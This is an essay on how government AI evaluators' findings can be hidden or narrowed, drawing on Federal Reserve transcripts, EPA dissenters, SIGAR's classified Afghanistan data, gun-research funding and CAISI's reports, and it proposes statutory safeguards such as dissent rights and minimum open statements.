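These are raw counts, so calmer economic conditions could explain part of the fall. Swank and colleagues doubt this, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and only five in the earlier one. They think some of the debate moved to private meetings before the committee met, and they quote a former governor who described Greenspan visiting governors to explain his view. The regional bank presidents did not take part in those discussions, which may be why their dissents fell less.

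Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found the same pattern in 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair's proposal 29% of the time before the change. Their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points afterward, and the presidents' rate by about four.

Less disagreement could mean that members were afraid to stand out, or that they came better prepared and so agreed more often. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to separate the two. They reasoned that newer members would react most to publicity because outsiders knew least about their ability. They compared how newer members' and veterans' speech changed between 1989 and 1997, using 920 observations of 19 members, each covering one member at one meeting. The comparison controls for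 events that affected the whole committee, such as a recession.

They also divided each meeting into the discussion of the economy and the discussion of policy. Members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance, so extra preparation should show up there. In the policy discussion, members respond to the chair, who speaks first, so conformity should show up there. The table gives the change for a newer member relative to a colleague with 20 more years' experience, as a share of the average before the transcripts became public.

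| Part of the meeting | Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +78% |
| Policy | Separate statements | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | +3.5% |

Newer members brought more evidence but took less part in the argument. The direct evidence on dissent is the weakest part of the study. The effect is small, and it lost statistical significance with a different number of topics in the language model. Applying the same method to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent gave an effect in the same direction, but it wasn't significant.

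Hansen and colleagues then measured whether other members, including Greenspan, later took up the topics that newer members had raised. This happened more after 1993, which suggests that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. The researchers caution that this doesn't show interest-rate decisions improved. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that openness made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though secrecy worked better during booms. That estimate depends on how their model determines which policy was right.

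None of these studies tested a right to publish written dissents. The Federal Reserve committee's votes were on record throughout, and the change was that its conversations became public. Publicity might silence an evaluator's staff more, because Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms and their transcripts are published after five years, while the staff would have less job security and their dissents would be public immediately.

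The Bank of England's committee argues freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second, members read out prepared explanations of their positions. As a sensible compromise, the bank agreed in 2015 to publish transcripts of the second day only, eight years after the meeting. An AI evaluator could similarly keep its team discussions private and publish the signed finding and any written dissent.

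### The open letter from environmental staff

Staff who have no formal procedure for dissent can still dissent publicly, but at greater risk. On June 30, 2025, employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent their administrator, Lee Zeldin, a "Declaration of Dissent" criticizing the agency's treatment of science and its workers, and posted it online. More than 170 employees signed, some anonymously. Three days later the agency put about 140 of the signers on leave and under investigation.

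The EPA accused employees who signed a letter of dissent of misleading the public, and Zeldin announced "zero tolerance" for employees who undermined the administration's agenda. In September 2025 the employees' union counted nine dismissed probationary workers, six notices of removal and about 100 two-week suspensions without pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). A letter from senators published by Senator Murray's office (2026) later put the total at 20 dismissals, with the rest suspended.

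The signers had reason to think they were safe. *Newly released EPA Documents Support Employees Free Speech Rights* (PEER, 2026) reports that some had asked the agency's ethics officials for advice beforehand. PEER has an interest in the dispute because it helps represent the dismissed workers, but *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* (Bogardus, 2026) also reports that ethics staff found the signers within their rights. Six dismissed employees have appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' cases and seems not to have ruled yet. In July 2026 more than 20 senators asked Zeldin to reverse the punishments.

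Other agencies reacted differently to similar letters, so whether signers kept their jobs depended on who ran their agency. By PEER's account, signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline, and FEMA reinstated more than a dozen after eight months on paid leave.

The EPA letter criticized policy and leadership, unlike a biologist's objection to one word in a test report, but it shows why a law should define the protected act precisely. An employee who files a dissent under a statute can cite the clause that allows it, whereas the EPA's signers had to rely on general free-speech rights that may take years to enforce. The NRC's experience suggests that a formal procedure won't stop subtler retaliation, such as keeping someone out of meetings.

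### Dissent in a very small team

Anonymity can protect a dissenting employee from strangers and from the developer, but it does little to protect her from her own managers. Suppose four people run the biology test. If three sign the finding and an anonymous dissent appears beside it, their colleagues will know who wrote it. Even if the evaluator withholds all four names, a supervisor guessing at random has a one in four chance of being right, and will probably recognize the author from the argument.

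Publishing only the number and subject of dissents would reveal less. An entry might read "Dissents: one, on whether the model crosses the biology threshold". A committee would then know which finding to ask about, and nothing dangerous would be printed. But readers wouldn't know whether the dissenter thought the finding too mild or too harsh, or whether the reasons were sound. A narrow subject could also identify the dissenter, for example if the team has only one virologist.

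The evaluator could instead publish a yearly total of dissents. With 40 staff, the chance of guessing the author at random falls to one in 40, but readers would learn only that someone had disputed something. Neither version hides the author from a manager who has to read the dissent to answer it. Hiding the author from the manager requires sending the text to a body outside the department, such as the panel that would settle disputes over redactions, and letting that body obtain the reply.

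A better option is to ask every team member to judge every finding. Each would record "above" or "below" the threshold, with a short reason, before the director gives a view and before seeing the others' answers. The evaluator would then publish the tally, such as three to one. Nobody would have to volunteer as a dissenter, and readers would learn the direction of the disagreement. Collecting the answers first also avoids the problem Federal Reserve members faced when they had to respond to a chairman who had already spoken. With a three to one tally, a supervisor guessing who dissented would still have a one in four chance of being right, and a unanimous tally would reveal everyone's answer.

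A drafter could combine the tally with a right to publish a full dissent:

1. Each person who worked on a test shall record a judgment before the Director comments on the result. The Director shall publish the tally with the finding.
2. Any of them may file a dissent of up to two pages. The Director shall publish it with the finding, with or without the author's name as the author chooses, and may remove only what the redaction rules allow.
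3. If the author prefers not to publish the text, the Director shall publish the subject and direction of the dissent, and the author may send the full text to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.
4. The Director shall publish a signed reply within 14 days. A late reply does not delay the dissent.
5. If the department dismisses, transfers or downgrades an author within two years, it must prove that it would have done so anyway.

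Clause 5 matters most in a small team, where the law can't hide a dissenter's identity from her managers and can only make retaliation harder to defend. Whistleblower law may not cover a scientist who disputes only a close technical judgment, so the clause should protect anyone who files a dissent, even if the dissent turns out to be wrong.

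## When the government classifies the findings

Officials can defeat most reporting duties by classifying a finding, which usually makes any dissents from it secret too. Opponents of these duties could argue that the duties themselves cause secrecy. An official may leave an adverse finding unclassified in a file, but mark it secret once a law requires its publication. The war in Afghanistan is a good test of this claim, because an American inspector general published figures on the war every three months while the military classified more and more of them.

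### Data that disappeared from the Afghanistan reports

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee American spending on rebuilding the country. By 2019 about 63% of that money had gone to the Afghan army and police. SIGAR's quarterly reports therefore tracked whether those forces were keeping their soldiers and holding territory.

| Date | What changed |
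|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The NATO command classifies the summary of its assessments of Afghan forces |
| January 2015 | The command classifies the answers to some 31 of SIGAR's questions, then releases most of them within days |
| October 2017 | It classifies or restricts casualties, attrition, exact force strength, equipment readiness and performance ratings |
| January 2018 | The Pentagon bars SIGAR from publishing who controls Afghanistan's districts |
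| February 2018 | The command lifts the bar |
| April 2018 | It releases the forces' actual strength again |
| April 2019 | SIGAR reports that the command has stopped assessing the districts |

The public lost access to the most information in October 2017. SIGAR (2017) lists 33 measures that the command had newly classified or restricted. The command had sent many of them to SIGAR as unclassified on September 21, then classified them retroactively on October 15, about two weeks before the report came out. SIGAR could still publish approximate troop numbers, but no longer how close the forces were to their target strength, which it had reported since about 2012.

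The January 2018 instruction was stranger because, according to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2018), the Pentagon had never before told the office to withhold information marked "unclassified". On February 15 the command said the instruction had been an error, and SIGAR published the figures in an addendum (2018). The Afghan government's share of districts had fallen from 72% in November 2015 to 56% in October 2017, while the insurgents' share had doubled to 14%.

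A year later the command permanently stopped producing the figures. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) quotes the command's explanation that the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. An earlier commander had set a goal of government control over 80% of the population by the end of 2019. The last published figure was about 63%, according to SIGAR's podcast *Operation Oversight* (2019). The Lead Inspector General (2019), who coordinates oversight of overseas military operations, reported that the command also dropped a tracker of reforms in the Afghan forces. SIGAR then relied more on counts of enemy attacks, which the command restricted in 2020.

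The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021. SIGAR (2026) put American spending on them at nearly $90 billion in its final report, before the office closed on January 31, 2026.

### Whether publication caused the secrecy

The people who ran SIGAR thought officials used classification to hide bad results. John Sopko, who led the office for most of its life, said in July 2021 that commanders kept changing their measures to make success easier to show. Then, "when they couldn't even do that, they classified the assessment tool," according to the Project for Media and National Security. CBS News' *U.S. mission in Afghanistan was "two-decade long effort fraught with waste"* reports that his successor, Gene Aloise, said officials classified the statistics "every time" the office published some of them. Both men had spent years fighting the Pentagon for data, so they weren't neutral, but the withheld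 figures included most of the unflattering ones.

The military gave a different reason. Military Times' *US officials classify crucial metrics on Afghan casualties, readiness* (2017) reports that, after a legal review, the American command concluded that the data belonged to the Afghan government, which wanted them withheld. But SIGAR's table gives the Afghan government's decision as the reason for only one of the 33 measures, casualties, which an army that is losing soldiers has good reason to hide from its enemy and its recruits. For the other 32 it gives a new interpretation of the NATO mission's classification guide. The American commander, General John Nicholson, later asked the Afghan government to let him release 18 of 29 types of data, according to SIGAR (2018), so he at least didn't think all of them needed protection.

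Some of the secrecy looks more like confusion than concealment. In December 2017 the Pentagon published population-control figures and exact target strengths in its own report, weeks before it restricted the same kinds of data in SIGAR's. Sopko complained that officials were classifying data "in a seemingly haphazard fashion", according to Inside Defense's *DOD corrects Afghan end-strength figures reported to SIGAR*. The Lead Inspector General's reports also lost much of the same data that autumn (Lead Inspector General, 2017), so the military wasn't simply punishing SIGAR. But those reports were public too, so publicity could still have been the cause.

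The timing weakens the claim that the duty alone caused the secrecy. SIGAR had published exact troop numbers since 2009, and they stayed public for most of eight years. Publicity also helped to reverse some of the secrecy. In 2015, after critical editorials in major newspapers, the military released most of the newly classified answers but kept readiness data secret (Federation of American Scientists, *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data*, 2015). In 2018 it restored the district figures 16 days after SIGAR told the public it had been barred from publishing them.

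In January 2019, President Trump complained that the enemy studied inspectors general's reports and said they should be "locked up", though he would let members of Congress go in and read them, according to Business Insider. A month later the reports were still coming out as usual, because nobody had turned his remark into a directive (Federation of American Scientists' *IG Reports on Wars Abroad Unaffected by Trump Rebuke*). The district assessments ended soon afterward, but the command had made the last one in October 2018, before he spoke.

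Publication probably gave officials a motive for secrecy, and bad news from the war made them act on it. That is a weaker claim than opponents make, and it doesn't show that a reporting duty leaves the public worse off. Without SIGAR, the public would probably have seen few of these figures. CAISI's reports stopped in 2026 even though no reporting duty was in place.

The end of the district assessments is better evidence for the opponents. The Pentagon barred publication of the figures, the command released them again after public criticism, and a year later it stopped producing them. If officials stopped because they could no longer hide the results, the duty deprived the military of its own information. But they had other reasons. The assessments were partly subjective, the results had barely moved since 2017, and American strategy had shifted toward negotiating with the Taliban.

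### Who may classify, and why the limits rarely bite

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic American rules for classifying information. The president, the vice president and officials the president designates can classify information, and some of them can delegate that power. The information must be under the government's control and fit a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems that affect national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage disclosure could cause. The commerce secretary can classify up to "secret", the middle of three levels, so the secretary could classify an adverse finding from CAISI.

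Most secret documents come from an easier process called derivative classification, in which an employee with a security clearance copies a marking from an earlier document or follows an official guide, without having to describe the damage again. The Afghan data stopped being public in much the same way, though under NATO's rules. If the agencies running the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 write a similar guide, staff might have to mark every result secret without a senior official ever deciding that a particular result was dangerous.

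Working with allies makes secrecy even easier. The order presumes that disclosing information a foreign government gave in confidence will cause damage, so a joint British and American test could become secret because of the British contribution. In Afghanistan, the Pentagon had to respect markings set by the NATO staff of General Nicholson, an American who commanded both the NATO mission and the American forces there.

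The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on motive, and a finding can be both embarrassing and dangerous to release. An official needs only one plausible harm to justify classifying a document, and most people who might object can't read it. Judges usually accept the government's sworn explanation. Employees can go to prison for leaking a secret, but officials risk very little by classifying too much. Although the order allows penalties as severe as dismissal, the official's own agency normally decides whether to impose them.

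The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, can order an agency to declassify something it should never have classified, though the agency can appeal to the president. The office seems to have rarely, if ever, used this power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SIGAR's staff judged in 2017 that none of the newly withheld data could threaten the American or Afghan missions, but the military didn't have to accept their judgment.

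### Controlled but not secret

Officials can also restrict information without classifying it. Under a 2010 executive order, agencies mark some material as "controlled unclassified information", including trade secrets, export-controlled data and certain details about infrastructure. The marking must be based on an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy, but ordinary employees can apply it without describing damage to national security.

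In 2019 the military marked SIGAR's data on anticorruption work at the Afghan interior ministry "unclassified but not publicly releasable". The Pentagon's weapons testers used a similar restriction for the controlled edition of their annual report. Such a marking is an easier way for an official to hide a finding than classification. In the earlier model of the official's choice, classifying a finding reduced the official's payoff by 6. If a control marking reduces it by only 2, the official will prefer the marking to both classification and release.

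A reporting duty should therefore state that a control marking is never enough reason to withhold a finding. The Freedom of Information Act already requires an agency that refuses a request to rely on one of the Act's exemptions, not on the marking alone.

### What deserves to be secret

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of AI testing secret. Developers could train on published questions, and some tests reveal what the government knows. Hacking tasks written by the NSA might show which software flaws the agency has found, and a biology test might draw on classified research into pathogens. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

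Evaluators' findings can help attackers directly. If a finding describes a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, anyone who reads it can use that request until the developer fixes the problem. Such a finding might need only a few months of secrecy, because the danger fades after the fix. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, remain dangerous for decades. A law that sets the same period of secrecy for every finding will therefore keep some secret too long or release others too soon.

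None of these reasons requires officials to hide that a test took place, and only some of them apply to its overall result.

### How the remedies have worked

The simplest remedy is to require an unclassified summary. SIGAR's statute required unclassified reports with an optional classified annex, and the office had issued 53 by October 2021. The reports never stopped, but they lost many of their most useful numbers because the statute didn't specify which figures to include.

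A summary can also arrive too late. SIGAR wrote a classified report warning that the Afghan air force couldn't maintain its aircraft without American contractors. The Pentagon usually issues a declassified version in under two months, but this time it took more than a year. The public first read the warning five months after the Taliban won (Associated Press' *Before pullout, watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse* (2022)). In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister for security clearance in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election.

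A classified annex keeps the details available to legislators. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) moved withheld figures into annexes, so members of Congress could still ask for them. But many of their staff lacked clearances, and those who read the annexes couldn't discuss them in public. *Unanswered Questions and Why We Need To Know The Answers* (Sopko, 2021) argues that the missing data would have helped Congress judge whether to end the effort earlier. Congress instead raised security funding for Afghanistan from $4.3 billion in fiscal 2017 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 2019. Better access might not have changed those votes, since the public figures were already discouraging.

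Annexes can also stay secret after the reason for secrecy has gone. In 2021 leaders of both parties on the House Oversight Committee asked agencies to declassify SIGAR's annexes. The Afghan government, which had asked for some of the secrecy, no longer existed. In December 2022 the committee's Republicans were still asking, and worried that the agencies had done nothing (House Oversight Committee Republicans, 2022). An AI evaluator's annex should therefore lose its classification on a fixed date unless an official renews it in writing. The law should also guarantee security clearances for some staff of the committees that receive the annex.

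Outside review works best when the reviewer makes the final decision. After Kabul fell, the State Department asked SIGAR to consider about 2,400 redactions to reports on its website, saying that the information could endanger Afghans. The requests included the name of the former Afghan president and a reference to an army base in Alabama. SIGAR checked each one and accepted four. It could reject the rest because the reports were its own and already public. It had no such power over the classified annexes, because the agencies that had classified the data decided whether to release them.

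Congress gave outsiders more power over the records of President Kennedy's assassination. A 1992 law created an independent board that could order their release, and only the president could overrule it. The board opened most of the records in the 1990s, but presidents of both parties postponed the last releases well past the law's 2017 deadline. A law could give the panel proposed earlier for redaction disputes the same power over AI findings.

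### A law ordering release

Congress can also order the release of particular information. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to release information on possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studies coronaviruses. No member of either house voted against it, and President Biden signed it on March 20. Its lead sponsor, Senator Hawley, later proposed compulsory AI testing.

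| What the act ordered | What the director released |
|---|---|
| Declassify "any and all information" on potential links by June 18 | A ten-page report on June 23, with a separate classified annex |
| Give the name, role, symptoms and date of illness of each institute researcher who fell ill in autumn 2019 | A statement that several had fallen ill, with a general account of their symptoms and no names |
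| State whether each visited a hospital | A statement that nothing indicated a hospital stay for symptoms consistent with COVID-19 |
| Describe the institute's work with or for the Chinese military | A short summary of joint research and other ties |
| Redact only to protect intelligence sources and methods | A newly written summary, so readers couldn't see what it left out |

The public report said that some of the researchers' symptoms were consistent with COVID-19 but could have had other causes, and that the evidence neither supported nor refuted either main theory of the pandemic's origin. Hawley and other legislators complained that the administration hadn't obeyed the law. The administration may have been unable to publish more detail without exposing a source, since a list of one laboratory's sick employees could show China how American intelligence had learned about them.

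Biden had signaled this result when he signed the act. He promised to release as much as possible "consistent with my constitutional authority" to protect national security, which left the decision to him. Congress had passed the act unanimously, but neither the act nor any other quick method let it enforce its own reading. Congress had also asked for everything, so the administration had to choose what to leave out. A request for a few specified facts would have been harder to answer with a summary.

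### A minimum open statement

A law on AI findings could therefore require a statement, shorter than the summary proposed earlier, that stays public even when officials classify everything else. For a cyber test, it might read:

- Model: the developer's name for it
- Tested: March 1 to April 2, 2027
- Subject: cyberattacks
- Threshold: crossed

The last line needs a third possible answer, "no clear result", or officials will be tempted to report doubtful cases as "not crossed". The law might say:

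1. The Director shall publish these four facts within 30 days of each finding.
2. No official may classify them, and no control marking or agreement with a developer may delay them.
3. Only the President may postpone a statement, in writing, for up to 60 days at a time. The President shall send the committees the reason.
4. The Director shall send the full finding, including any classified annex, to the committees by the day the statement is due.

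The second clause responds to what happened in Afghanistan, where officials withheld figures that they themselves had marked unclassified.

The statement would protect most of what deserves secrecy. It contains no test questions that a model could be trained on and no methods that would reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. Like the longer summary, it shows criminals which model is worth stealing or tricking, but for an unreleased model, publication could wait until launch, up to the 90-day limit proposed earlier.

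Over time, the statements might reveal a secret threshold. Suppose five public models score 40, 50, 58, 63 and 75 on a public hacking test, and the statements show that only the top two crossed the threshold. A foreign analyst could infer that the threshold lies between 58 and 63, and a developer could try to keep its next model just below it. This is a real drawback, although the government could reduce it by using several tests and changing them regularly.

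A harder case is a foreign model that American intelligence has obtained secretly. Naming it would reveal the theft to its developer, so the president would have to postpone the statement, perhaps for years. Clause 3 allows this but makes each postponement visible to the committees.

The executive branch would probably object to the whole arrangement. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over classified information to the Constitution, and a president might refuse to accept any limit on that authority. The objection is weaker if the president can personally postpone disclosure. A president who refused anyway would be withholding four lines, which is harder to defend than withholding a 60-page report full of technical detail.

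The public couldn't check whether a "not crossed" statement was true, because the evidence might be secret. Committee members with clearances could compare the statement with the full finding, which is why clause 4 sets the same deadline for both. If the two didn't match, the members could say so publicly without revealing the details.

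## When the government narrows what is tested

The duty to publish even a four-line statement applies only when there is a finding. If officials drop biology from the evaluator's work, there will be no biology findings to publish, no drafts for an inspector general to compare, and nothing for the lead biologist to dissent from. A test register would not list the missing test, and few readers would look for it. When the military stopped assessing Afghan districts, outsiders noticed because SIGAR had been publishing the figures. Most subjects in AI testing have no such published history, so outsiders would be less likely to notice if testing stopped.

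### Five ways to test less

The most open way to narrow testing is to remove a subject from the evaluator's mandate. When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, the announcement promised a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* points out that the announcement did not mention loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The words "such as" allow CAISI to study that danger, but CAISI could also ignore it without neglecting its mandate.

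Officials can also keep a subject on the list of things to test but remove its funding or staff, as the Pentagon did when it cut its weapons testing office. An evaluator with only one virologist loses most of its biology testing when she leaves.

Raising the danger threshold can change the conclusion without changing the test. If the biology threshold moved from helping "a person with a basic science degree" to helping "a person with no scientific training", the model from the April 5 finding might fall below it. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement and proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards. Since the cyber threshold is secret,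 outsiders couldn't tell if it had moved.

A shorter testing window makes rare successes easy to miss. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, the chance of seeing at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 27% in three. An evaluator with time for only three attempts would probably report that the model can't complete the attack.

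Finally, an evaluator can choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a danger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. An evaluator that wanted to understate a model's abilities could leave out such aids. The study also measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. That limit is sensible for a public document, but it means the study does not show how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

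### Firearms research after 1996

The best-documented American case of narrowing began in 1996, when Congress added a condition to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The Dickey amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", but did not mention research.

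Congress also redirected some of the agency's funding. The agency had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun violence research the year before, according to *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019), a briefing for legislators. An early version of the bill would have cut the agency's budget by that amount. The final version kept the total the same, but the accompanying report directed $2.6 million to the study of brain injuries.

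| Period | Federal money for firearms research |
|---|---|
| Year before the amendment | About $2.6 million at the CDC |
| Fiscal 1997 | The CDC's $2.6 million goes to brain injuries |
| Until fiscal 2019 | No dedicated money at the CDC, and small grants from other agencies |
| Fiscal 2020 | $25 million, half for the CDC and half for the National Institutes of Health |

CDC officials told GAO in 2017 that they had read the amendment as a ban on advocacy, not research. They cut back on the research because the agency had lost the amount it spent on the subject and they feared losing more if the work continued. The National Institutes of Health, under the same wording since 2011, didn't see it as much of a limit and kept funding work on violence and firearm safety. The threat to its budget therefore explains the CDC's retreat better than the legal text does.

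The effects on gun research lasted for a generation. KFF Health News cites a 2017 analysis that found gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis but received less than 1% as much research funding. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2020) quotes an expert who in 25 years had not advised a doctoral student to become a gun researcher. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), Congress clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence, but the agency said it couldn't proceed without funding. The House then voted to give the CDC alone $25 million for 2020, but the final deal, in December 2019, gave it $12.5 million.

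A duty to report to Congress would have done little here, because Congress had arranged the result and knew about it. The same could happen to an AI evaluator. A congressional majority that disliked adverse findings could bar CAISI from using its funds to "promote restrictions on AI" and move its biology budget to measuring office productivity. The staff would still be allowed to test models for biological weapons risks, but they would have no money for it and a good reason to avoid the subject.

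Legislators can also restrict publication directly. The Tiahrt amendments, first passed in 2003, stop the federal firearms bureau from disclosing the contents of its gun-tracing database, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security. Schwartz says they are permanent unless Congress repeals them, whereas Congress has to renew the Dickey amendment every year. She adds that an agency unsure whether a study is allowed may ask GAO for a ruling in advance. That would help an evaluator facing a vague ban, though a favorable ruling wouldn't restore lost funding.

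In this situation, public reports have an advantage over reports to legislators because they reach people who can fund the work elsewhere. California and New Jersey, for example, began funding their own gun violence research. A state or a foreign evaluator could likewise study a neglected AI subject if it could get access to the models.

### The research office at the Environmental Protection Agency

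At the EPA, the executive branch narrowed the research. The Office of Research and Development had done most of the agency's science since 1970. According to SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency’s Assault on Science* (2026), the Trump administration began closing the office's projects on climate change and environmental justice in January 2025, and fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher with 18 years at the agency, for objecting. The agency then dissolved the office. Some of its scientists moved to the divisions that write regulations, and others to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions under the agency's administrator.

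Bogardus and Borst (2026), in *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers*, reported in April that the new office was to have about 500 staff, a third of the old one's number at the end of the Biden administration. A memo they obtained required the office's work to match "Agency and administration priorities". Work serving the needs of federal and state agencies also had to be "supported by appropriate political leadership". The memo's stated aim was "no surprises". A retired senior EPA scientist told them that the approach seemed to replace a multiyear research plan with case-by-case decisions.

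On June 4, 2026, Maureen Gwinn, the office's senior scientist and a longtime career official, testified to a House subcommittee. She said she had written the memo herself, after discussions with the agency's leaders about making sure research "is in agreement with administration priorities", according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). Asked whether the agency had delayed, modified or declined projects for political reasons, she acknowledged some delays in work on subjects affected by executive orders. She had no examples with her and said she would have to get back to the committee.

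A government can keep a subject from being tested without banning it, by requiring approval for every project and not approving some of them. This method leaves little evidence. A researcher who expects a refusal won't propose the project, so even a complete list of refusals would understate the effect.

The administration's supporters have a reasonable case for the change. GAO and the National Academy of Sciences had both criticized EPA research, partly because the old office was isolated from the rest of the agency. *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (Arcand, 2026) reports an EPA official's account of continuing research on microplastics and long-lasting industrial chemicals. But even the subcommittee's Republican chair, Scott Franklin, warned the agency against "stretching scientific capacity too thin" (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science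 office*). The agency had asked Congress to cut its science and technology budget by about a third, from $756 million to $501 million (EPA, 2025, *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan and Congressional Justification*).

PEER counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists in roughly the first four months of 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 180. Studies take a long time to publish, so the drop probably reflects scientists leaving and slower clearance more than a change of subjects. Gwinn said it was too early to tell whether science at the agency had improved or declined.

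A 1980 law might have prevented the EPA from closing its research office. It required the agency to maintain a "separately identified" program of long-term research and to spend 15% of its research money on long-term work. The House Science Committee described both requirements in its briefing paper for the June hearing, *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026), but did not say whether the agency still met them. The EPA could argue that the law protects a program and that it closed only an office. Democrats may press the point soon. Representative Zoe Lofgren told Curwood and Doering, in *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (2026), that the committee would take up EPA science in January.

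### What CAISI stopped reporting

The clearest gap at CAISI concerns Chinese censorship. Khanna's August letter to the commerce secretary cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing on content manipulation by Chinese models. CAISI's public evaluations support those reports.

| Published | Model | Cyber | Other abilities | Resistance to misuse or hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
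| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | No | Cyber only | No |

Assessments of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared after the June halt, so the halt was looser for Chinese models than press reports suggested. The naming of American models was also inconsistent. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave cyber scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models by name, but the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, did not.

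CAISI first left censorship out of its evaluations in May, a month before the executive order and the instruction to stop publishing, so neither can explain that omission. The previous December, CAISI had been expanding its censorship testing. Using a larger set of questions, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English.

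The published record doesn't show whether CAISI stopped the tests or only stopped releasing the results. Khanna wrote of a "refusal to publish" but also asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda, so he evidently didn't know. Officials have run such tests without announcing them. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments had been asking Chinese models standard questions, work that nobody had previously reported.

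CAISI may have narrowed its testing for innocent reasons. Its budget is a small fraction of the British institute's, and it has lost staff, according to ABC News. Models' cyber abilities were improving quickly, and a model that repeats propaganda mostly in Chinese is a less urgent problem for Americans than one that breaks into networks. CAISI still works on risks other than cyber. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made with CAISI to help agencies judge chemical risks.

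Scarcity explains some omissions better than others. For Kimi K3, the evaluators said the way the model was hosted had limited them to selected cyber tests. Moonshot AI planned to release the weights four days later, which would have removed that obstacle, but the evaluation, as updated on August 12, still covers only cyber. For GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and tested it on many subjects. It already had the censorship questions, so adding them would probably have taken little work, and it gave no reason for leaving them out. The staff may have had a reason, and if CAISI had to publish it, outsiders wouldn't need to guess.

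### Safeguards and how officials could evade them

A law could require CAISI to test for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The idea has some support on the right. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for authorizing CAISI in law and protecting its mission from political turnover. But an official could meet the biology requirement with ten easy questions a year, so the law should also require CAISI to test every leading model it examines on each subject, using methods its own specialists have approved in writing. The list will become outdated, so CAISI should be free to add subjects but not to remove them.

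Each December the evaluator would publish a test plan for the next year, listing the subjects, the number of models it expects to test and the specialist hours for each subject. The plan wouldn't reveal the questions, so it would do little to help developers prepare. Officials could make the plan vague ("biology, as resources permit") or abandon it partway through the year. The remedy is a signed year-end comparison of what the evaluator planned and what it did.

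The evaluator would have to tell the committees and the public 30 days before it stops testing a subject, and give its reasons. To prevent it from evading this rule by never formally dropping a subject, the law could count a subject as dropped once 12 months pass without a completed test, or once its planned hours fall by half. Officials could also give the same reason every time, such as "limited resources", so they should have to say which work received the hours instead.

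Staff scientists could have the right to begin tests without approval, using perhaps a tenth of the evaluator's hours and computing budget. This is the opposite of the EPA's approval rule. Managers could still obstruct them by withholding computers or security clearances, or by transferring them, and developers could refuse access to their models. The right would be strongest for models with public weights, which the staff can download without anyone's consent, as they did with GLM-5.2. The evaluator should also log every proposed test that managers reject or leave waiting for more than 30 days, and send the log to the inspector general.

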